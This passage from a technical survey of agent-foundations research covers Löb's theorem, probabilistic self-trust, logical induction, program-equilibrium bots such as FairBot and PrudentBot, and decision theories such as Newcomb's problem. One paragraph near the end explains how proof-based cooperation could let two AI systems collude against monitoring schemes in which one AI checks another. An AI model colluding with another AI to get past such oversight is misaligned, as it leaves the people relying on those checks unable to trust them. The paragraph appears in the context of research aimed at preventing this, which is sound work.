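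Ahrenbach keeps the principle that Weaver gives up. In Ahrenbach's "Löb-safe" logics of 2024, whatever an agent knows is true, and an agent never believes a contradiction. Ahrenbach blocks Löb's proof by dropping introspection, one of the conditions the proof depends on, for both knowledge and belief. In one of the two logics, an agent believes φ only if it considers it possible that it knows φ. A stronger rule, that an agent believes it knows whatever it believes, would bring introspection back.

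The proof-based agent cannot use this approach, because any theory as strong as Peano arithmetic has introspection automatically. The logics also remain inconsistent for agents that can form sentences about their own knowledge. Let D be the sentence "the agent does not know D". If the agent knew D, D would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know D, which is what D states, and the logic has proved D. But Ahrenbach keeps the rule that an agent knows everything the logic proves, so the agent does know D, which is a contradiction. The logician Richard Montague published an argument of this kind in 1963, and it does not use introspection. The logics were devised for agents that can form sentences like D, but the models Ahrenbach uses to show that Löb's theorem cannot be derived contain no such sentences.

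## Self-trust for agents that reason with probabilities

An agent that acts only on proof must be certain that its successor's reasoning is sound. People expect their later judgement to be mostly right, though they cannot prove it. An agent that assigns probabilities to statements might trust itself in the same way, unless arguments like Löb's rule out this weaker trust too.

### Löb's theorem for probabilities

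In April 2013, Stuart Armstrong examined whether Löb's theorem has a probabilistic version. Let P('φ') stand, inside a theory, for the probability that the theory assigns to the sentence φ. The quotation marks show that the theory refers to φ by its code number. Under a probabilistic version of the theorem, any theory that proves "if P('φ') is at least 0.9, then φ" would already prove φ.

Armstrong found a counterexample in the sentence 0 = 1. The theory proves that 0 = 1 is false, so it can prove that "0 ≠ 1" has a probability as close to 1 as one likes. If it also knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it can prove that P('0 = 1') is less than 0.9. An "if" statement with a false condition is true, so the theory proves

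P('0 = 1') ≥ 0.9 → 0 = 1.

A consistent theory does not prove 0 = 1, so the probabilistic version fails. This argument does not work in Peano arithmetic with provability in place of probability, because Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

With probabilities, Löb's argument breaks down at introspection, the step from "φ is provable" to "it is provable that φ is provable". A theory that gives φ a probability of 0.91 may be certain only that this probability is above 0.9099, or above any other number less than 0.91. Let L be the sentence "if P('L') ≥ 0.9, then φ". Because of the small loss at introspection, the argument proves only something like "if P('L') ≥ 0.91, then φ". This is weaker than L, so it does not prove L, and the last steps of Löb's proof do not follow.

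This removes an obstacle but does not establish trust. The theory in the counterexample can already refute 0 = 1, whereas a parent needs to trust its child about sentences the parent has not settled. Armstrong thought an agent could trust its copies probabilistically, but only with a function P that was both well defined and computable.

### A probability function that describes itself

Paul Christiano had already proposed a candidate for P. According to MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013), the idea was his, and he developed it with others at the institute's workshops. He wrote it up with Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász as *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. The institute released a draft in March 2013 and, in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), described the result as a "loophole" in a theorem of the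 logician Alfred Tarski.

Tarski showed that no sufficiently expressive language can contain a predicate that picks out exactly that language's true sentences. Such a language would also contain a liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", which is true if it is false and false if it is true. Logicians usually either use a hierarchy of languages, each of which describes truth in the one below, or leave the liar sentence without a truth value. Christiano and his co-authors objected that the second approach also leaves many useful statements without a truth value.

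They gave sentences probabilities instead. Their function P is coherent, which means that it treats equivalent sentences alike, gives tautologies probability 1 and contradictions 0, and satisfies

P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).

*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains coherence in terms of models, the mathematical structures in which a theory's axioms hold. A function P is coherent if and only if someone could assign weights to the models so that, for every sentence φ, P(φ) is the total weight of the models in which φ is true.

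Ideally, P would know its own values. For all rational numbers a and b, one would like

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

The left side is about φ's actual probability, and the right side means that P assigns probability 1 to the statement on the left. No coherent function satisfies the principle. Let G be the sentence "P('G') < 1". If G's probability is less than 1, the principle requires P to assign probability 1 to the statement that it is less than 1. That statement is G, so this is a contradiction. If G's probability is 1, P assigns probability 1 to the statement that G's probability is less than 1. By the principle, G's probability must then be less than 1, which is also a contradiction.

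Christiano and his co-authors kept only the direction from left to right:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

Let W be the sentence "P('W') < 0.3". If P assigned W probability 0.2, it would assign probability 1 to the claim that P('W') is below 0.3, which is W itself. If P assigned W probability 0.4, it would assign that claim probability 0. Both cases are contradictory, so W must have probability exactly 0.3. P avoids a contradiction here because it leaves a tiny uncertainty about this value. It assigns probability 1 to P('W') lying between 0.2999 and 0.3001, or between any closer limits on either side of 0.3, but it gives a 30 per cent chance that P('W') is very slightly below 0.3 and a 70 per cent chance that it is not.

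Christiano and his co-authors used Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that such a function exists. For each coherent function P, they collected the coherent functions that are certain of every statement of the form "the probability of φ lies between a and b" that is true of P. They needed a P that belongs to its own collection. Kakutani's theorem guarantees one if certain conditions hold. One condition is that when a sequence of functions approaches P, and members of their collections approach some function Q, Q belongs to P's collection.

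The open intervals ensure this because if P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, any function sufficiently close to P also gives φ a probability strictly between a and b. An exact statement such as P(φ) = 0.3 could become false after an arbitrarily small change in P.

The theorem shows that P exists, but no program can compute it. Suppose a program could compute P to any precision. It could then go through all sentences in order and, for each sentence φ, add either φ or "not φ" to Peano arithmetic, choosing whichever looked more likely given its earlier choices. This would produce a consistent theory that settles every sentence of arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. The incompleteness theorems of Gödel and J. Barkley Rosser show that no such theory exists.

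P also cannot assign probability 1 to the general statement that it obeys the reflection principle, because that would produce a contradiction. According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post announcing the result, the Löbian obstacle remained. Solving it would require a computable version of the theory and a demonstration of a self-modifying agent that used it.

### How procrastination returns

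In 2014, Benja Fallenstein showed that agents using this kind of P can fall into the procrastination paradox, in which each agent leaves a task to the next one forever. As a simple case, suppose agent n presses a button unless P gives at least a 99 per cent chance that a later agent will press it. Let φₙ mean "agent n or a later agent presses the button".

1. Suppose that P(φₙ) is less than 0.99 for some n.
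2. φₙ₊₁ implies φₙ, so P(φₙ₊₁) is also less than 0.99.
3. By the reflection principle, P is certain that P('φₙ₊₁') < 0.99. It is therefore certain that agent n presses the button.
4. This makes P(φₙ) equal to 1, which contradicts the first step.

P therefore gives every φₙ a probability of at least 0.99, and nobody presses the button.

The cause is the same tiny error that resolves the liar sentence. The sentence G, "P('G') < 1", has probability 1. P therefore assigns probability 1 to the claim that P('G') falls short of 1 by more than 1/n for some number n. But for each particular n, P also assigns probability 1 to the claim that the shortfall is smaller than 1/n. Herreshoff's agents had a similar fault in their beliefs about set theory.

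### Uncertainty about logical facts

A machine that reasons with probabilities has to start without many logical facts and work them out as it runs. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and three other MIRI researchers, gave the first satisfactory account of how it might do so. The paper's example is a computer whose program we know but whose output we don't. The output may depend on a coin toss we did not see, in which case we have to look at the coin. Or the program may calculate whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which we can settle just by thinking.

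Ordinary probability theory cannot represent the second kind of uncertainty. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner has to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good recognised this difficulty in 1950.

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that researchers had wanted from a reasoner with limited time. Some of these conflict. For example, no computable method can have beliefs that become logically consistent in the limit and also approach certainty about a general statement as it checks all the statement's instances. Their new method has 12 of the 17 properties, although they designed it for only two, that a program can carry it out and that nobody can in practice reliably win money by betting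 against it.

### The logical induction criterion

The second of these properties adapts an old argument for probability theory. In the 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability by arguing that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. This standard is too strict for a limited reasoner, because a bookmaker can beat the reasoner by knowing a theorem the reasoner doesn't. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider only bookmakers who also have limited time.

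"Logical Induction" treats beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a logical sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 75 cents on day n means the reasoner gives φ a probability of 75 per cent that day. A theorem prover publishes a finite, growing list of theorems. Each trader is a program that decides how many shares to buy or sell each day, based on prices up to and including that day's. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to write its order for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

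Traders may hold shares in sentences that have not yet been proved or disproved, so their wealth has no single value. The criterion therefore uses the worth of their holdings in every "plausible world". A plausible world labels each sentence true or false in a way that fits the theorems published so far under the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its possible wealth, over all days and plausible worlds, has a lower limit but no upper limit. A **logical inductor** is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

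Suppose a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. The prover then publishes "φ or ψ". At least one of the two is true in every world that remains plausible, so the shares are worth at least $10, even if neither φ nor ψ is ever proved. If the trader could repeat this forever, it would exploit the market.

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains why the criterion uses plausible worlds instead of simply paying traders when a proof appears. A market that paid only on proof would estimate whether sentences are provable. With plausible worlds, an unprovable sentence can keep a positive probability, and the probabilities of φ and "not φ" add up to 1.

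Orders must also vary continuously with prices. Otherwise a trader could buy the sentence "the price of this sentence today is less than 50 cents" whenever its price was below 50 cents and sell it at any other price. The trader would then buy or sell at every price. If the trader's order changes smoothly from buying to selling, there is a price in between at which the trader does neither.

### How to build such a market

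The construction begins with a program that sets prices against a single trader. The program uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that a continuous map from a cube to itself leaves some point unchanged. The map takes each price, adds the number of shares that the trader wants at that price, and cuts the result off at $0 and $1. At a price that the map leaves unchanged, the trader can want to buy only if the price is $1 and to sell only if it is $0, so it cannot profit from either trade, whatever turns out to be true.

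The program cannot always find these prices exactly, so it tries fractions until the trader's possible gain on day n is at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. The gains over all days then add up to less than $1.

To defend against all efficient traders at once, Garrabrant and colleagues combine them into a "trading firm":

- A program lists every efficient trader, by pairing every possible program with every possible time limit. Only the first n traders take part on day n.
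- Each trader appears once with every whole-dollar budget b. The firm scales down its orders so that it cannot lose more than b in any plausible world.
- The firm multiplies the orders of trader k with budget b by 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ᵇ⁾. All the traders together can then lose at most $2.

If any efficient trader could gain without limit, its small share of the firm would also gain without limit, and the other traders' losses could not cancel this out. But the price-setting program keeps the firm's total gain below $1, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

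### A far digit of π

Let the nth claim be that the A(n)th digit of π is a 7, where A(n) = Ack(n, n) and Ack is the Ackermann function. A(n) grows so fast that A(3) is 61 but A(4) has far too many digits to write out. Each claim is easy to state and has a definite answer, but the theorem prover will take an immense time to reach it.

Suppose the market keeps pricing new claims at 4 cents. A trader buys one share, waits until the prover has settled that claim, and then buys a share in another. After 1,000 purchases it has spent $40. If one digit in ten is a 7, it has received about $100. It risks little, because it never holds more than one unsettled share, and it can repeat this forever. If the market prices new claims at 15 cents, a trader can sell instead, taking in $150 for every 1,000 shares and paying out about $100.

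Neither price can last, so the price of the nth claim on day n approaches 10 cents. Each claim's price moves to $0 or $1 once the market learns the answer. The wait for an answer may be longer than the age of the universe, but the criterion requires only that a trader write its orders quickly, not that it profit quickly.

The theorem assumes that the far digits look random to the market, meaning that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out infinitely many of the claims in which the frequency of sevens differs from one in ten. If such a rule existed, traders would use it, and the prices would come to reflect it.

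### What a logical inductor learns

Garrabrant and colleagues prove the other properties in much the same way. They suppose that the market lacks a property and design a trader that profits from this. For example, suppose that the price of some sentence keeps swinging between 40 and 60 cents. A trader could buy one share at 40 cents, sell it at 60 and start again, gaining 20 cents each time while never risking more than 40 cents. So every price converges. In the limit, theorems have probability 1, contradictions have probability 0, and the probability that one of two mutually exclusive statements is true equals the sum of their probabilities.

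Prices can also become accurate long before the theorems are proved. If a program can quickly write down an endless list of theorems, a logical inductor learns to give the nth theorem a probability near 1 by day n, however long its proof is. For example, Peano arithmetic proves separately for each starting number that its Goodstein sequence reaches 0, so an inductor based on Peano arithmetic learns to give each new case a probability near 1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them.

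The inductor's prices are calibrated in the sense that, among sentences it prices at about 80 cents, 80 per cent are true in the long run, provided that this proportion converges. It may not converge if, for example, the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each block is wholly true or wholly false depending on whether some far digit of π is even. A price of 50 cents is right for each sentence, but after a billion true sentences in a row the prices will look badly calibrated.

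An inductor also learns to trust the theory it is based on, though not completely. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor is nearly certain by day n that no proof with at most f(n) symbols leads to a contradiction. But its probability that the theory is consistent in general stays strictly between 0 and 1, even in the limit, because the theory cannot prove its own consistency.

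The inductor handles liar sentences much as Christiano's function does, but by a procedure a computer can carry out. As n grows, the price on day n of the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is less than 80 cents" approaches 80 cents. It gets so close that no efficient trader can predict which side of 80 cents it will fall on.

### Trust in later beliefs

The result closest to what a self-modifying agent needs is about the inductor's own future prices. In simplified form, it is

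P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p,

where the vertical line means "given that" and ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to nothing". Suppose an inductor now thinks φ unlikely, and learns that it will later give φ a probability above 95 per cent. It then gives φ a probability of at least about 95 per cent now. This does the work of the soundness schema, □φ → φ, with high probability in place of proof. A related theorem rules out predictable changes of mind: the present price of a sentence is close to what the inductor expects the price to be later.

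An inductor should not always defer to its future self. Let φ be "my later probability for φ will be less than 0.5". If the inductor learns that this later probability will be 0.5 or more, it can infer that φ is false, so it should not adopt the later probability. The exact theorem allows for this by replacing the sharp condition P_later(φ) > p with one that takes effect gradually as the probability rises past p. If the inductor learns only that its later probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it assigns φ a probability of about 0.5.

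In a shorter account of the work, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) write that logical inductors "place strong trust in their own reasoning process". This trust covers later stages of the same process, so it would apply to a successor that simply continues its parent's calculation, but not automatically to one with a new design. It also holds only in the long run, over infinite sequences of sentences, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the particular sentence on which the parent's next decision depends.

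### Time, early beliefs and decisions

Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It searches blindly for prices and simulates more traders every day. Faster versions may exist, but no logical inductor over a theory like Peano arithmetic can have a computable bound on how long it takes to learn.

To see why, suppose a program could calculate, for each sentence and each margin, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were a theorem. One could then search for a proof of the sentence and, at the same time, for a margin that the price falls outside after the calculated day. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If not, its price settles below $1, so the second search does. Running both searches would therefore decide whether any given sentence is a theorem, which no program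 can do for such a theory.

The criterion also puts no limits on early beliefs. Anyone can replace the prices on the first billion days with nonsense, and the market still satisfies the criterion, because no trader can make an unlimited profit in finitely many days. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of an inductor that has not yet learned how "and" works. On day 17, it might give "φ and ψ" a probability of 0.12 and ψ alone only 0.01. The usual formula for the probability of φ given ψ would then yield 1,200 per cent.

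Finally, a logical inductor forms beliefs but does not act on them. It cannot select which questions to work on, so someone who wants to know about Goldbach's conjecture has no way to direct its computation there. Turning it into an agent raises a further problem. An agent with a fixed program has to consider what would happen if that program produced an output that it does not in fact produce. Such an output is logically impossible, and the five-and-ten problem arises from the same kind of question.

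Mathematicians often reason sensibly about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. In 1993, they could say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, certain unusual elliptic curves would exist. After the theorem was proved in 1994, strict logic allowed any conclusion from the same assumption. An inductor may assign reasonable probabilities in such cases before a proof arrives, but Garrabrant and colleagues could not guarantee that it would.

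They hoped the method would nevertheless inspire practical ones, as Ray Solomonoff's uncomputable theory of prediction had done. They suggested testing a collection of very fast traders, with approximate prices, on a limited subject to see whether the result would learn logical patterns.

### A Bayesian variant and heuristic estimators

A logical inductor is not Bayesian, because it does not start from one fixed probability distribution and update it on each new theorem. A simple Bayesian reasoner that did this would be open to manipulation. Suppose A and B are unsettled, independent sentences, each with probability 1/2. A proof that A implies B rules out the case in which A is true and B is false, which lowers the probability of A from 1/2 to 1/3. A proof that "not A" implies some other sentence would raise it again. Someone who chose which theorems to reveal could move the reasoner's probability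 for A up and down indefinitely while showing it only true statements.

Sam Eisenstat, a MIRI researcher, found a Bayesian approach that limits this. His reasoner treats theorems as if someone were drawing them at random from a fixed distribution over sentences and discarding any that contradict earlier draws. A sentence counts as true if it eventually comes up. Suppose the distribution gives A a weight of 1 per cent. As long as A is consistent with the draws so far, the chance that it comes next is at least 1 per cent, so its probability never falls below that. The weight on "not A" likewise keeps the probability of A away from 1. A fixed starting distribution also suits updateless decision theory, because an updateless agent judges actions by its original beliefs.

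Christiano returned to self-trust at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit he founded in 2021. He and his colleagues there studied "heuristic estimators", hypothetical programs that estimate a mathematical quantity from informal arguments as well as proofs. In 2024 they proposed that such a program should not be able to predict its own errors. If it estimates a quantity at 100 and also estimates that this figure is 5 too low, it should have answered 105.

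They also wanted the estimator's present estimate to match its estimate of what it would answer after seeing more arguments. A logical inductor has a similar property in the limit, but they wanted the property to hold exactly for every quantity and every set of arguments. They did not find an estimator with the properties they wanted. In the two estimation problems they tried, they ran into obstacles even with the weaker aim of making the errors average out to zero.

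## Programs that cooperate by proving things about each other

Löb's theorem keeps a proof-based agent from trusting its equal, because the agent can prove □φ → φ only for statements φ that it can already prove. But if a program can establish □φ → φ in some other way, the theorem lets it prove φ. A program's code can supply the implication by making φ true whenever the program finds a proof of φ. At MIRI's workshop in April 2013, six researchers used this to build programs that cooperate even though each could gain by cheating the other. They published the work in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014).

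### A game between programs that read each other's code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with the first player's listed first:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
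| First player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating. Two players who follow this reasoning get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

Now suppose each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. Changing one program can then change what the other does, so the argument for defecting no longer works. In the 1980s, R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. Two CliqueBots get 2 each, and a designer who replaces one of them with any other program gets at most 1. But adding a single comment to one copy makes both defect.

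A program could instead run its opponent's code and copy the result. If both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes.

### FairBot

FairBot cooperates with an opponent X if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise it defects. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as PA proves only true statements, because FairBot cooperates only when PA proves that its opponent will too.

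When FairBot meets another FairBot, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Löb's theorem settles the matter. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B "the second cooperates with the first". Peano arithmetic proves each of the following:

1. □B → A and □A → B. Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two halves of step 1.
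3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from steps 2 and 3.
5. A and B, by Löb's theorem.

Both programs therefore find the proofs they need and cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result in an unpublished draft. The derivation needs only the two implications in step 1, not the fact that the two programs are the same.

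### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, because it is easy to prove that CooperateBot will cooperate. FairBot therefore gets a payoff of 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a mistake. They imagine someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could "defect" by mutating into a form that puts the patient in hospital, where it might start an outbreak. It will not, but people don't feel obliged to cooperate in return by infecting their friends.

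Their PrudentBot cooperates with X only if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects.

PA+1 is Peano arithmetic with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The second condition needs this axiom to establish that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects only because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Peano arithmetic cannot prove that no such proof exists, since it would prove everything if it were inconsistent, but PA+1 can.

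CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 3. FairBot meets the condition, and Peano arithmetic can verify the PA+1 proof of this. That leaves only the first condition, which leads to the same pair of implications as in step 1, so PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate. PrudentBot also defects against DefectBot, and PA+1 proves this, so two PrudentBots cooperate with each other.

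The payoffs to the program on the left are:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot has to check how its opponent treats a third program. Suppose a program bases its choice only on what it can prove about how its opponent behaves towards it, and that it provably cooperates with FairBot. FairBot then provably cooperates in return, as CooperateBot does. The program has no basis for treating the two differently, so it must cooperate with CooperateBot as well.

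No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that defects against that one program and cooperates with all others.

### Why this is sturdier than copying

Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. They can also use different theories, as long as both theories include enough shared arithmetic to carry out the argument. For example, a FairBot that uses PA+1 will cooperate with one that uses Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Unlike CliqueBot, which compares text, FairBot and PrudentBot respond only to what their theories prove about behaviour. For programs like these two, Barasz and colleagues also found an algorithm that works out how any pair will treat each other without searching for proofs.

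Programs that use no proofs can also cooperate. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, considers a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. The chance of cooperating outright keeps the simulation from running forever, because one of the nested copies eventually cooperates without simulating. Oesterheld proved that this program and FairBot cooperate with each other. The program also cooperates with a version of PrudentBot that tolerates opponents with a small probability of cooperating with DefectBot. CliqueBot cooperates with none of these programs.

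### Searches that have to stop

No program can decide whether an arbitrary statement has a proof, so nobody could run FairBot as defined above. A version that can run, FairBot_k, tries every possible proof of up to k characters and defects if it finds none that its opponent cooperates. Two such programs cooperate with each other if k is large enough. Most people expect them to defect, because each seems to need a proof about the other's search for a proof about its own search, and so on until both reach the limit. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs would do, and at first every one of them either gave the wrong answer or reached the right one by an invalid argument.

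Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited proofs. Let □_n φ mean "φ has a proof of at most n characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Suppose a theory proves

for every k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

where the limit f(k) grows sufficiently faster than the logarithm of k. Then there is some threshold above which the theory proves p(k) for every k. For two copies of FairBot_k, let p(k) be "FairBot_k cooperates with itself" and let f(k) = k. The program's code guarantees the implication, so the two copies cooperate once k is large enough.

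The logarithm appears because a single proof of fixed length covers every k above the threshold, and applying it to a particular k adds little more than the digits of k. In binary, 10¹⁰⁰ has 333 digits, so the proof fits easily within a limit of 10¹⁰⁰ characters. Critch also had to show that the steps inside Löb's argument stay within the limit, since a proof that another proof exists may be longer than the original. The theorem also covers different programs with different limits, provided that each program's limit is higher when its opponent's code is longer.

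The same theorem can produce mutual defection. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. When its proof-length limit k is large, two copies of CUPOD defect against each other and get 1 each, because a proof that CUPOD defects against its own copy would make it do so, and it finds one. This happens even though CUPOD looks more cooperative than FairBot, since it never defects against a program that cooperates with it. With a limit of only ten characters, CUPOD cooperates even with DefectBot, because the proof that DefectBot defects is too long.

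The outcome when FairBot meets CUPOD was harder to settle. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, which suggests that they make opposite choices. Since no opponent can exploit FairBot, it would have to be the one to defect. But in some proof systems the swap might make a proof longer and push it over the limit. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) built a proof system in which the swap leaves every proof the same length. They proved that in this system FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever the limit. They also confirmed that two FairBots cooperate for large k, and had a computer check all their proofs.

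It is less clear that PrudentBot works with limited searches. Barasz and colleagues had expected all their results to carry over to such searches "with the right parameters". Duclaux and colleagues studied a PrudentBot that uses one theory and one limit k for both of its searches. To cooperate with FairBot_k, it must prove within k characters that FairBot_k's own search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates will fail. This is closely tied to proving that the theory has no proof of a contradiction up to about k characters long. An exhaustive check would prove that, but nobody knows whether a proof of only about k characters exists. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with its own copy if the proof it needs fits within the limit, and defects against both otherwise. A PrudentBot that kept PA+1 for its second search might avoid the problem, since it could take consistency as an axiom.

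### Writing the proof instead of searching for it

Even a limited search takes far too long if it tries every string. With an alphabet of 50 characters there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100, and a real proof would be much longer. Critch and colleagues pointed out that two FairBots would finish in a fraction of a second if the first string they tried happened to be the right proof. In December 2026 Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2026), showed in *Direct construction of proofs in polynomial time* how a program could write that proof itself. The time this takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, whereas exhaustive search takes exponential time.

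For two identical programs, Slepnev reduced the task to a single program, called Program, that must return a proof of the sentence

P: "Program returns a valid proof of P".

The proof has to justify all the steps that produced it. A complete record of those steps cannot do this, because it would have to include the steps that write the record, and writing one step takes more than one step. Slepnev's solution uses two subprograms:

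1. Helper returns a proof of the sentence H: "If Helper returns a valid proof of H, Program's output will be a valid proof of P."
2. VerifyHelper runs Helper, records every step and checks the result. It turns this record into a proof of the sentence V: "Helper returns a valid proof of H."
3. Program combines the two proofs. H means "if V, then P", so P follows, and Program returns the combined proof.

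Helper can prove H without first knowing that it will succeed, because H is the conditional statement that if Helper returns a valid proof of H, the other steps work. To prove this, Helper needs only general proofs, written into its code in advance, that the simulator and the proof-checker work on every input. The long record appears only in the proof of V. The proof of H uses a short general argument to cover the code that writes the record, so no record has to contain itself.

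H closely resembles the sentence L in the proof of Löb's theorem, "if L is provable, then φ", except that H refers to the output of a particular program rather than the existence of a proof. Slepnev got the key idea from the free version of Sonnet, one of Anthropic's AI models, and has not yet turned the construction into working code.

The construction is less robust than FairBot, because a small change to a program's code can invalidate the prepared proof even if the program's behavior stays the same. Slepnev suggests that agents could publish partial proofs about themselves for others to build on. He also gives the method a modest role, as a "handshake" by which agents confirm a joint plan they have already negotiated. This fits a difficulty that Barasz and colleagues had noted in games with several good joint outcomes, where programs like FairBot can make an agreement safe but do not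 determine which agreement to make.

### What the programs must know about each other

All these results assume that each program reads its opponent's true code. Barasz and colleagues called this perfectly reliable exchange artificial, and said their theorems showed that such cooperation was possible, not that it was practical. Analysing code is also hard. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament of programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which analysing an opponent's code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored the code. Language models may be better at this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), they wrote programs that parsed their opponents' code and adapted to it.

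Programs can cooperate without complete knowledge of each other, but they need a good deal of it. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can always change what their programs do without the other program noticing, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, so both defect. They then simulated populations of eight kinds of program, each with partial information about its opponent. In one set of simulations, a program cooperated only if it assigned a probability of at least 80 per cent to its opponent being one it would cooperate with under full information. No program cooperated when the information removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty about which program the opponent was, but every population ended in full cooperation at 48 per cent. These figures assume that proving a search has failed always takes a longer proof than the search's own limit allows.

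Duclaux and colleagues studied transparency partly to learn how to prevent cooperation. Some safety methods have one AI check or argue against another, and these methods fail if the two AIs cooperate against the people relying on them. FairBot's reasoning would work equally well for such a pair, because it doesn't depend on whether their cooperation is good for anyone else.

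## Decision theories that approve of themselves

FairBot and PrudentBot follow rules that their programmers chose, but an agent that can rewrite itself can choose its own rule. If it finds that another way of making decisions would serve its goals better, it has a reason to switch. A decision theory is reflectively consistent if an agent that follows it would not choose to replace it.

Friendly AI researchers tested decision theories for reflective consistency partly to avoid wasted work. *UDT1.01*, a 2024 review of this research, points out that if a machine will predictably change its decision procedure as soon as it can, everything its designers proved about the old procedure will no longer apply, so they should have studied the procedure it would end up with.

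The formula for expected utility does not settle how an agent should decide, because it uses P(o | a), the probability of outcome o "if the agent does a", and that "if" can be defined in different ways. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) points out that a deterministic program will take exactly one action, so someone has to define what would happen if it took another. In evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent treats its action as evidence and uses the probability of o given that it does a. Causal decision theory (CDT), the academic standard, counts only what the action causes. Its proponents take a diagram of causes and effects, cut the arrows that lead into the action, set the action to a, and trace the consequences.

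### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case in which the two theories disagree, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A Predictor with an excellent record offers you two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and Box B is opaque. You may take both boxes or only B. The Predictor has already put $1 million in B if it predicted that you would take only B, and otherwise has left B empty.

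| | B is full | B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Take only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |

A causal agent takes both boxes. Its choice cannot change what is in B, and in either column it gets $1,000 more by taking both. An evidential agent takes only B, because that would be good news about the contents. If the Predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, agents that take only B receive $990,000 on average, and agents that take both receive

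0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

Suppose the causal agent learns about the game a day early and can bind itself to take only B. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, notes that all decision theories recommend doing so, since a resolution made before the Predictor looks will cause the Predictor to fill the box. CDT therefore fails the test, because the causal agent prefers, by its own standard, to become an agent that decides differently.

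The agent would not turn itself into a consistent one-boxer either. A rewrite at noon can influence only predictions made after noon. If the Predictor had examined the agent that morning, the agent would see nothing to gain from giving up box A, so it would design a successor that still takes both boxes in that case.

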